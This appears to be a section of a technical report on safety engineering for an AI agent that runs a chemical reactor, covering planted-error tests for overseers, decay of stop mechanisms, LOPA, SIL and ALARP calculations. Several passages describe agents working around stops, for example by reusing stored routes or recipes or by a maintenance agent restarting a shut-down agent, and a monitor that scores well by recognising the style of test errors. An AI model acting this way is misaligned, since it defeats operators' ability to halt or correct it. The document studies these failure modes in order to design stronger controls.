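At the reactor, a planted error could be a request for more feed while the uncooled peak is already at 108 °C. The request must never be able to reach the valve, so the engineers should insert it into the operator's display and block it from going further even if the operator approves it. The operators should know that such tests take place, but not when. To pass, an operator has to reject the request within the time the contract allows. The request also needs a hidden label so that everyone can discard it at once if a real alarm sounds.

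The arithmetic behind the 299 tests also limits how far a plant can rely on people. If an operator catches all of 29 planted errors, the plant can be 95% confident that the operator's miss rate is at most 10%. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% would take 299 planted errors without a miss, or a year and a half per operator at one error per shift and 200 shifts a year. Pooling the team's results is quicker but can hide one person who misses a third of the errors. Planting more errors per shift distorts the result, because people look harder when they expect to find something. A plant should therefore rarely assume that a single operator catches more than about 90% of errors, and should use the trip where it needs a higher rate.

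An overseer has to stop dangerous requests in time, as well as detect them. Suppose an operator notices 90% of dangerous requests and acts in time on 80% of those, and the action works 80% of the time. The operator then prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 58% of the harm. These are the most favourable values in one of Srivastava's invented examples.

An AI monitor is easier to test than a human overseer, since it can review thousands of planted errors overnight. But errors written by one person or one model may resemble each other, and a monitor could score well by recognising their style rather than the danger. Past incidents and near misses at the plant are a better source of test cases. Srivastava concedes that tests with planted errors are costly and that people can game them. No study has yet shown that these tests predict how overseers perform in real emergencies.

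### How a working stop loses its effect

A stop can pass every test and later fail even though nobody has changed it. In Han and Boyle's delivery example, the supervisor could close a region by withholding routes. This stopped working once the agents had saved old routes and repaired broken links. Deliveries became faster, no agent exceeded its permissions, and the problem did not show up in the ordinary measures of performance. Only trying to close a region would have revealed it.

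Han and Boyle explain this by separating what creates an ability, what sustains it and what permits its effects. Fresh routes gave the agents the ability to deliver, saved routes now sustain it, and the authority to dispatch a vehicle permits its effects. Withholding routes cut off only the fresh ones, which the agents no longer needed. The proposed replacement is a gate that sends a vehicle only if the request carries a current authorisation for its region. The agents can then keep their saved routes, because better planning doesn't get a vehicle through the gate. The gate fails only if some dispatch can bypass it, for example because a dispatcher has delegated its authority to another agent.

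The same thing could happen at the reactor. Suppose the operators pause production by not sending the agent its next recipe. If an update gives the agent a memory, it can start the next batch from a stored copy. If the operators instead end the agent's program, a maintenance agent could treat the shutdown as a crash and restart the program, with both agents doing their jobs as intended. A shut-off valve in the feed pipe that opens only with a current authorisation for that batch would keep working in both cases.

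New permissions can have a similar effect. An account that lets the agent adjust the motor drive to save energy also lets it lower the stirrer speed that the trip depends on. Han and Boyle argue that permission to improve performance should not implicitly include permission to weaken a control, because the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. Somebody therefore has to approve any weakening of a control as a separate decision.

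A model update doesn't change the trip's valves, but it can change the demands on them. If the new model runs the reactor closer to its limits, the vessel may be heating faster when it reaches 95 °C. In that case, the 299 tests no longer represent the demands on the trip.

Wear happens more slowly, and measured times can reveal it early. If the inhibitor valve took 9 seconds to open at the first proof test, 11 at the second and 14 at the third, it has passed each time but is getting slower. This would not show in a record that listed only "passed" for each test.

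For agents that learn during operation, Han and Boyle suggest copying a group of agents from a shared history, letting the copies develop differently and giving each the same restriction. The plant should therefore also test its agent with the memory it has built up, because a fresh copy may obey a stop that the experienced agent has learned to work around.

### What to recheck at the reactor

Retesting everything after every change would be so expensive that people would start to avoid either the tests or the changes. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence list the components it depends on and how strongly. The response then depends on the size of the change:

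| Evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer valid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

These defaults are suggestions, without data behind them. If evidence lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch leads to a retest, which gives engineers a reason to fill in the list. For equipment, the size of a change has to mean its possible effect on the plant, because changing a limit from 110 to 130 °C alters one character in a file but could destroy the vessel. Many small patches can add up to a major change, which the table does not cover, so the plant also needs a fixed date for a full retest.

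Engineers would consult Han and Boyle's record for each intervention, the "revocability record", before an update. Whoever proposes the update has to state which claims of control it preserves, replaces or leaves without support. For the reactor's trip, the record could begin like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Close the feed and inject the inhibitor at 95 °C |
| Effect it blocks | Contents above 110 °C and still reacting |
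| Behaviour it allows for | The agent may send any permitted command, repeat refused ones and keep a memory |
| Behaviour it does not allow for | The agent changes the trip, its sensor or the minimum stirrer speed |
| Evidence | Test results, with the recipe, stirrer blade, software versions and date |
| Service to preserve | None, since this is an emergency stop and the batch is lost |
| Expires | Six months after the last proof test |

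The rest of the record lists the events that trigger a recheck and the test that each one requires:

| Event | What may have changed | Test before relying on the trip again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | How fast the vessel heats when it reaches 95 °C | Run the agent in simulation and compare with the contract's limit |
| New account, permission or tool | What the agent can reach | Try every forbidden command from the agent's own accounts, with the equipment disconnected |
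| New memory, or another program that can restart the agent | Whether a stop lasts | Stop the agent in a harmless run and watch the feed valve for the length of a batch |
| New recipe or stirrer blade | Mixing time and heat released | Time the mixing at the thickest point; test the inhibitor on a sample |
| Work on the sensor, valves or tank | Whether everything is back in service | Test the whole path from sensor to nozzle, then check the hand valves |
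| A slower valve, or sensors that disagree more | Wear | Repair it or shorten the test interval |
| A real trip, a near miss or a missed planted error | An assumption in the contract | Compare the records with every declared condition |

Some of these events happen without anyone at the plant deciding on them. A supplier may update a model that the plant reaches over the internet, or the agent's behavior may change because of what it has stored in its memory. The plant should therefore fix the model version where it can and automatically compare the agent's accounts and software versions with the record before each batch. If something differs, the plant can keep the uncooled peak below 110 °C, where the vessel does not need the trip, until someone has done the test.

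## Estimating the risk that remains and deciding whether to accept it

A trip that passes every test still leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide whether the plant may run with that risk. The trip may fail when needed, or it may work and still leave some harm, such as a ruined batch. Harm can also occur in circumstances that the intervention contract does not cover.

### What engineers can add up

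Engineers can calculate the expected harm from failed and successful interventions. Let D be the number of demands a year and ε the probability of failure on demand. If a failed intervention causes harm F and a successful one leaves harm S, the expected harm per year is

D × [ε × F + (1 − ε) × S].

Harm outside the declared conditions is much harder to estimate. Some of it occurs when a condition in the contract turns out to be false, and a plant can measure how often that happens. If the stirrer is too slow on 5% of demands, as in the earlier example, the trip fails on almost 6% of all demands instead of 1%.

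The rest of the risk comes from conditions that nobody wrote down. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a trained model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. An intervention's failure probability can be defined the same way, as the total probability of the conditions in which it fails. But engineers can't assign a probability to a condition they haven't thought of, so they can't include it in the total.

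Operating experience sets only a weak upper limit on how often the trip fails. If the trip works on all 20 demands in ten years, the engineers can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than 14% of demands, counting failures from any cause.

### The reactor's figures

The reactor has two demands a year. The contract specifies a failure probability of 0.01 per demand, which tests have to support. This gives 0.02 runaways a year, or an average of one every 50 years. A runaway here means that the contents pass 110 °C and are still reacting.

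Suppose the vessel also has a pressure-relief system, a disc that bursts and lets the hot contents escape through a wide pipe into a catch tank. The relief system fails 1 time in 100, and when it does, the vessel explodes. If it fails independently of the trip, there are 0.0002 explosions a year, or one every 5,000 years.

The two safeguards could easily share a cause of failure. For example, hardened resin might block both the inhibitor nozzle and the relief pipe. If 5% of trip failures also disable the relief system, the number of explosions a year is

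0.02 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0012,

or one in about 840 years. This is six times the figure for independent failures.

Making the relief system ten times as reliable would reduce the figure only to 0.0010, whereas halving the share of common failures would reduce it to 0.0007. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) compares related causes to storms and lightning, which can each occur alone but often come together. It notes that analysts commonly calculate the probability of such combinations with Markov models, which track how a system moves between states. The reactor's 5% would still be mostly a judgement, because a plant whose trip fails once in 50 years never has enough failures to measure it.

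Successful trips ruin 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 batches a year. At €30,000 per batch, this costs about €59,000 a year, while the expected property damage from explosions is about €6,000 a year. A single total in euros would mostly measure ruined batches, so the plant should report possible deaths separately.

Now suppose that a new AI agent runs the reactor closer to its limits, and the number of demands rises from two to ten a year. Everything in the calculation increases fivefold:

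| Per year | Two demands | Ten demands |
|---|---|---|
| Runaways | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Explosions, with independent failures | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Explosions, with 5% shared failures | 0.0012 | 0.006 |
| Batches lost to successful trips | 1.98 | 9.9 |

The agent has not damaged any safeguard, and the trip still meets its contract. A test of the trip alone would therefore not detect the increase.

The factor of five is too high for hidden faults, such as a stuck valve, because each fault can cause at most one explosion before someone finds it. The factor is too low if the agent also makes each demand harder to meet.

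The number of demands is uncertain too. If a plant has counted two demands in its first year, the true average could be as high as 6.3 a year at 95% confidence. After ten years with 20 demands, the upper limit falls to 2.9 a year.

### Layer of protection analysis

Process engineers usually organise such calculations as a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Chambers (2020), of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the method in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. Analysts take one dangerous scenario and list the events that could start it, with a yearly frequency for each. They multiply each frequency by the failure probabilities of the protective layers, then add up the results and compare the total with a target.

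Suppose the reactor's target is at most one explosion in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The first analysis assumes that the trip and the relief system fail independently:

| Initiating event | Times a year | Trip fails | Relief fails | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent feeds too fast | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00009 |
| Cooling fails | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00007 |
| Operator adds the wrong amount | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
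| Total | 2.0 | | | 0.0002 |

The operator's figure comes from 80 manual additions a year with an error in one of every 200. Each row meets the target on its own, but the total is twice the target. Chambers has seen many analyses that considered only one initiating event and so could underestimate the protection needed.

The layers must also be independent of the initiating event and of each other. HSE's laboratory presents this rule as a guard against related failures (HSL, 2016). The first row may break the rule, because an agent that feeds too fast may also have slowed the stirrer, which would make the trip fail. The analysts can use 0.01 for the trip in that row only if something outside the agent's control keeps the stirrer at 60 rpm.

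Chambers applies the same reasoning to a fuel tank. If the level gauge sticks, the high-level alarm that relies on it fails too. Even when the gauge works, Chambers assumes the alarm has a failure probability of at least 0.1, because the gauge does not meet the standard for safety systems.

Analysts also may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. It seems reasonable to apply this limit to an AI agent, since the agent is part of the ordinary controls. A year without incidents would then not justify removing the agent's failure from the list of initiating events.

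### Safety integrity levels

Once the analysts know how reliable a safeguard has to be, they can assign it one of the safety integrity levels (SILs) mentioned earlier. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
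| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The middle column is for safeguards with at most one demand a year, and the last is for those in frequent or continuous use. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates the difference with a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown, which responds to separate demands, and flight-control software, which runs continuously. With two demands a year, the reactor's trip strictly belongs in the last column. Multiplying the number of demands by the failure probability still gives a cautious estimate, because it overstates the effect of hidden faults.

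If the trip's failures are independent of the relief system's, the trip needs a probability of failure on demand, the simpler measure, of 0.005 to meet the target, which is within SIL 2. If 5% of the trip's failures are shared with the relief system, it needs about 0.0008, which is SIL 3 and takes far more evidence to demonstrate. Separating the two safeguards may therefore be cheaper than improving the trip.

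A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve. It also sets requirements for how engineers design and check the function, because the failure rate of its parts does not account for design mistakes.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Meeting a numerical target doesn't always settle whether a risk is acceptable. British law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explains how inspectors applied this test to sites with major hazards. It classes risks as intolerable, tolerable if ALARP, or broadly acceptable. For a worker, an annual chance of death above 1 in 1,000 is usually considered intolerable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

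Suppose five operators share a post beside the reactor, each working there for a fifth of the year, and an explosion kills whoever is there. At 0.0012 explosions a year, each operator's annual chance of death is about 1 in 4,200, which is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). With ten demands a year, that chance rises to about 1 in 840, which is intolerable.

In the middle region, HSE asks operators what more they could do and why they have not done it. Under the court judgment that HSE cites, operators can reject a further measure because of its cost only if the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

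Suppose a relief pipe that shares nothing with the trip costs €200,000 and lasts 20 years. It would cut explosions from 0.0012 to 0.0002 a year. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. With a rounded €2 million for a death and €5 million for property damage, the benefit over 20 years is about

0.001 × €7 million × 20 = €140,000.

The cost is 1.4 times the benefit. HSE's guidance starts from a minimum ratio of 1, which should rise with the risk, and mentions 10 as a suggested maximum. At 1 in 4,200, the operators' risk is close to the intolerable region, so the plant should probably install the pipe. A further system that cost €2 million and removed the remaining 0.0002 explosions a year would cost 71 times its benefit, so the plant could reasonably decline it.

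The result is only as accurate as the failure probabilities, and it leaves out the conditions nobody wrote down. HSE partly deals with this by requiring established good practice whatever the estimated risk. An operator therefore cannot use a favourable calculation to justify running a plant without a trip. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, operators also have to subtract from a measure's benefit any risk it transfers to other people. If the new relief pipe discharged over a public footpath, its benefit would be smaller.

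### Whether an AI component can have a failure probability

The reactor calculation treats the agent as a source of demands, which a plant can count. Treating an AI model as a safeguard with its own failure probability is more controversial.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, explains that established safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it in safety functions. These standards distinguish random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, from systematic failures, such as a mistake in a program. A systematic failure has a definite cause and disappears only if someone changes the design or procedure. The report describes methods for using AI in safety functions, but says compliance is hard to demonstrate when the model is not transparent or complete. If the model keeps learning, its behaviour can also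 drift from what engineers tested.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues against measuring AI as if it were hardware. Software failures are systematic, so treating them as random is technically infeasible and doesn't help find the design faults that cause them. Engineers normally address this by using stricter development methods where a failure would be worse. Khlaaf points out that this isn't enough for machine learning either, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns.

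In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then check whether the model stays within that limit. The test makes many small random changes to an input and records the model's confidence in the wrong answer it favours most. It fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how often a wrong answer would pass a set threshold. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the estimates differed from the exact result by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

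If that 1% means one percentage point, the error could be as large as the reactor trip's whole failure allowance. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the values are not always normally distributed and that the result depends on which samples are chosen. The test also measures only small changes around known inputs, so it may miss an entirely new situation.

Levy and Perl say that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the aviation industry's standard. But software can meet an unsafe specification, as MCAS did in the 737 MAX crashes, so a low rate of software failures does not show that the specification is safe.

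Pai's definition helps explain the disagreement. A fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic. But its inputs vary, so it can have a meaningful failure rate for a specified mix of inputs. Pai notes that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for ordinary software, but expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components. In Pai's example, a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at an airport has a target of 0.0002 failures per flight.

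*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also considers its statistical methods largely applicable to any technology, but calls for extra care with problems such as overfitting, where a model does well on familiar data but poorly on new data. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that developers will never have enough images to show that a classifier meets strict safety limits. As with the trip's tests, the images would also have to be independent and represent everything the camera would encounter.

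A number is therefore easiest to justify for a fixed model with a narrow task and a well-known mix of inputs, such as a camera that checks whether a gate is closed. It is hardest to justify for an agent that runs a reactor, because the agent's own actions determine which states it encounters next. An update can change the mix of states even if the model makes no more mistakes on the old test cases. A plant can avoid much of the dispute by counting the demands the agent places on the safeguards and giving the agent no credit as a safeguard itself.

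ISO/IEC is developing a technical specification, TS 22440, that may settle some of this, because it can set requirements that a technical report such as TR 5469 does not. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, work on the first part began in February 2025. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and the use of AI to design and check safety functions. Voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

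### One model at many sites

A risk that is small at one site can be serious when the same model runs many sites. Suppose 100 identical reactors use the same agent, and a faulty update sends all of them to 95 °C on the same day. If each trip has a 0.01 probability of failing, the expected number of runaways that day is one. With the relief systems and 5% shared failures, the chance of at least one explosion is about 6%. Even if every trip works, the company loses 100 batches and must refill 100 inhibitor tanks.

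When demands come together, the yearly average for each reactor may look much the same as if they came separately. Srivastava therefore distinguishes expected losses from extreme ones, and includes shared causes when assessing how widely harm can spread. Introducing an update at a few sites first limits the damage it can do. Five reactors together normally have fewer than one demand a month, so four demands in the first month would be a good reason to stop the rollout.

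Robot fleets can be harder to stop than to deploy. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for robot safety, note that workers may have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut robots down or reconfigure them. If 200 technicians can each visit five robots a day, reaching every robot in a fleet of 10,000 takes ten days. Stopping them over a permanent network connection would be faster, but Alt and colleagues warn that such a connection creates security and privacy risks. Each machine should therefore have a local stop that works without the network or the AI.

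### Delayed and indirect harm

An intervention can't help if nobody notices a problem until the harm has occurred somewhere else. Alt and colleagues give the examples of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler and an automated laboratory that releases a hazardous compound. Their claim that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact is too broad, since chemical safety rules also cover toxic releases and long-term exposure. The criticism is fairer for robot safety rules that focus on collisions, because a robot can hand over the knife slowly and gently without exceeding any speed or force limit.

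The resin reactor could also cause delayed harm. Suppose the agent shortens the reaction to save time, and the resin passes the factory's tests but weakens after three months in use. The temperature never reaches 95 °C, so the trip never has to act and the LOPA has no entry for this harm. If the plant makes one batch a day, about 90 batches may be in use before the first one weakens.

Srivastava separates such cases from harm caused by technical failure, because a system can cause harm while doing what people intended. At the plant, the analysts should follow the product to its users and ask how those users would discover a defect. Keeping samples and recording which customer received each batch would make a recall possible. Holding the first batches made with a new setting until they pass an ageing test would be better, because the resin would not yet be in use.

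### Measures that need no timely stop

The most reliable way to deal with a late intervention is to design equipment that does not need one. ISO/IEC's 2024 report cites an order of priority from IEC 61508, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and information for users last. Several kinds of measure can reduce harm even if every stop fails:

| Measure | Example | What remains |
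|---|---|---|
| Less stored energy | A feed tank too small to supply a dangerous amount | Slower production; someone may refill it too early |
| Smaller batches | Two small vessels instead of one large one | More batches, and possibly more demands |
| Lower speed | A gearbox that limits a robot arm to half speed | The arm can still crush someone against a wall |
| Physical barriers | A fence around a robot, or a blast wall by the reactor | People who go inside for maintenance |
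| Containment | A vessel strong enough for the highest possible pressure | A ruined batch, and perhaps a damaged vessel |

For the reactor, limiting the stored energy is probably the best choice. Each kilogram of unreacted raw material can heat the contents by 0.4 degrees. If the agent can draw only from a 60 kg tank, it can add at most 24 degrees. Even from 85 °C, the top of the permitted range, the contents would reach only 109 °C without cooling. Before an operator refilled the tank by hand, a chemist would take a sample to confirm that the material had reacted.

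This also protects against many circumstances that nobody has listed. The temperature stays below 110 °C even if the sensor drifts, the stirrer stops or the agent behaves in a completely new way. The protection would fail if someone filled the tank with a chemical that released twice as much heat, because 60 kg could then heat the contents by 48 degrees.

Halving the size of a vessel and its contents about halves the energy an explosion would release. The highest temperature without cooling stays the same, because the raw material m and the heat capacity C in the formula T + qm/C are both halved. The smaller vessel also cools better because it has more surface for its volume. But if the plant runs twice as many batches with the same number of demands per batch, it will have twice as many demands, each with about half the possible damage.

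Lower speed is more effective against impacts because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a robot arm at half speed has a quarter of the energy. The speed limit must be in the gearbox or an independent drive. Fences protect people at any speed, but Alt and colleagues point out that the fences also prevent robots and people from working closely together.

Containment is most useful when engineers know the worst possible pressure. A blast wall or a remote control room can save the operators in an explosion, though it does not prevent one. Moving the operators' post behind a wall that always protects them reduces the annual chance of death in the earlier calculation to almost zero, but the expected damage to the vessel stays the same.

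### Forbid, limit, require approval or accept

For each command, the plant can now forbid it, limit it, require approval or accept it. The class of the command's effect, from automatically reversible to irreversible, is a good starting point. If the effect is irreversible and the agent does not need the command, the plant should forbid it. If the agent does need it, a limit enforced outside the AI is usually better than approval, which suits only commands that can wait.

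| Command | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change the trip or recalibrate its sensor | Forbid | The agent does not need it, and it could disable the trip |
| Raise the feed | Limit | The agent needs it, but the uncooled peak must stay below 110 °C |
| Start a new recipe | Require approval | It can wait, and a chemist can check it |
| Adjust the cooling slightly, with little unreacted material | Accept | The controller can reverse it within minutes |

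The plant then has to decide whether to accept the agent as a whole, because individually acceptable commands can still cause too many demands. At ten demands a year, the risk to operators beside the vessel is intolerable, so the plant should not use the agent, however much production it adds. Srivastava similarly holds that no business benefit can outweigh a prohibition. With two demands a year and a separate relief pipe, each operator's annual chance of death falls to about 1 in 25,000. The plant could reasonably accept that risk if no further measure passes the cost test.

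The decision should record who accepts the risk, what harm successful interventions will still cause, and which circumstances nobody has tested. It should also have an end date and a condition for reconsidering it sooner. For the reactor, that condition could be at least four demands within six months. The chance of this is about 2% if the true rate is two demands a year, and 73% if it is ten. The plant could then remove the agent from control and find out why demands have increased before the trip has to work again.
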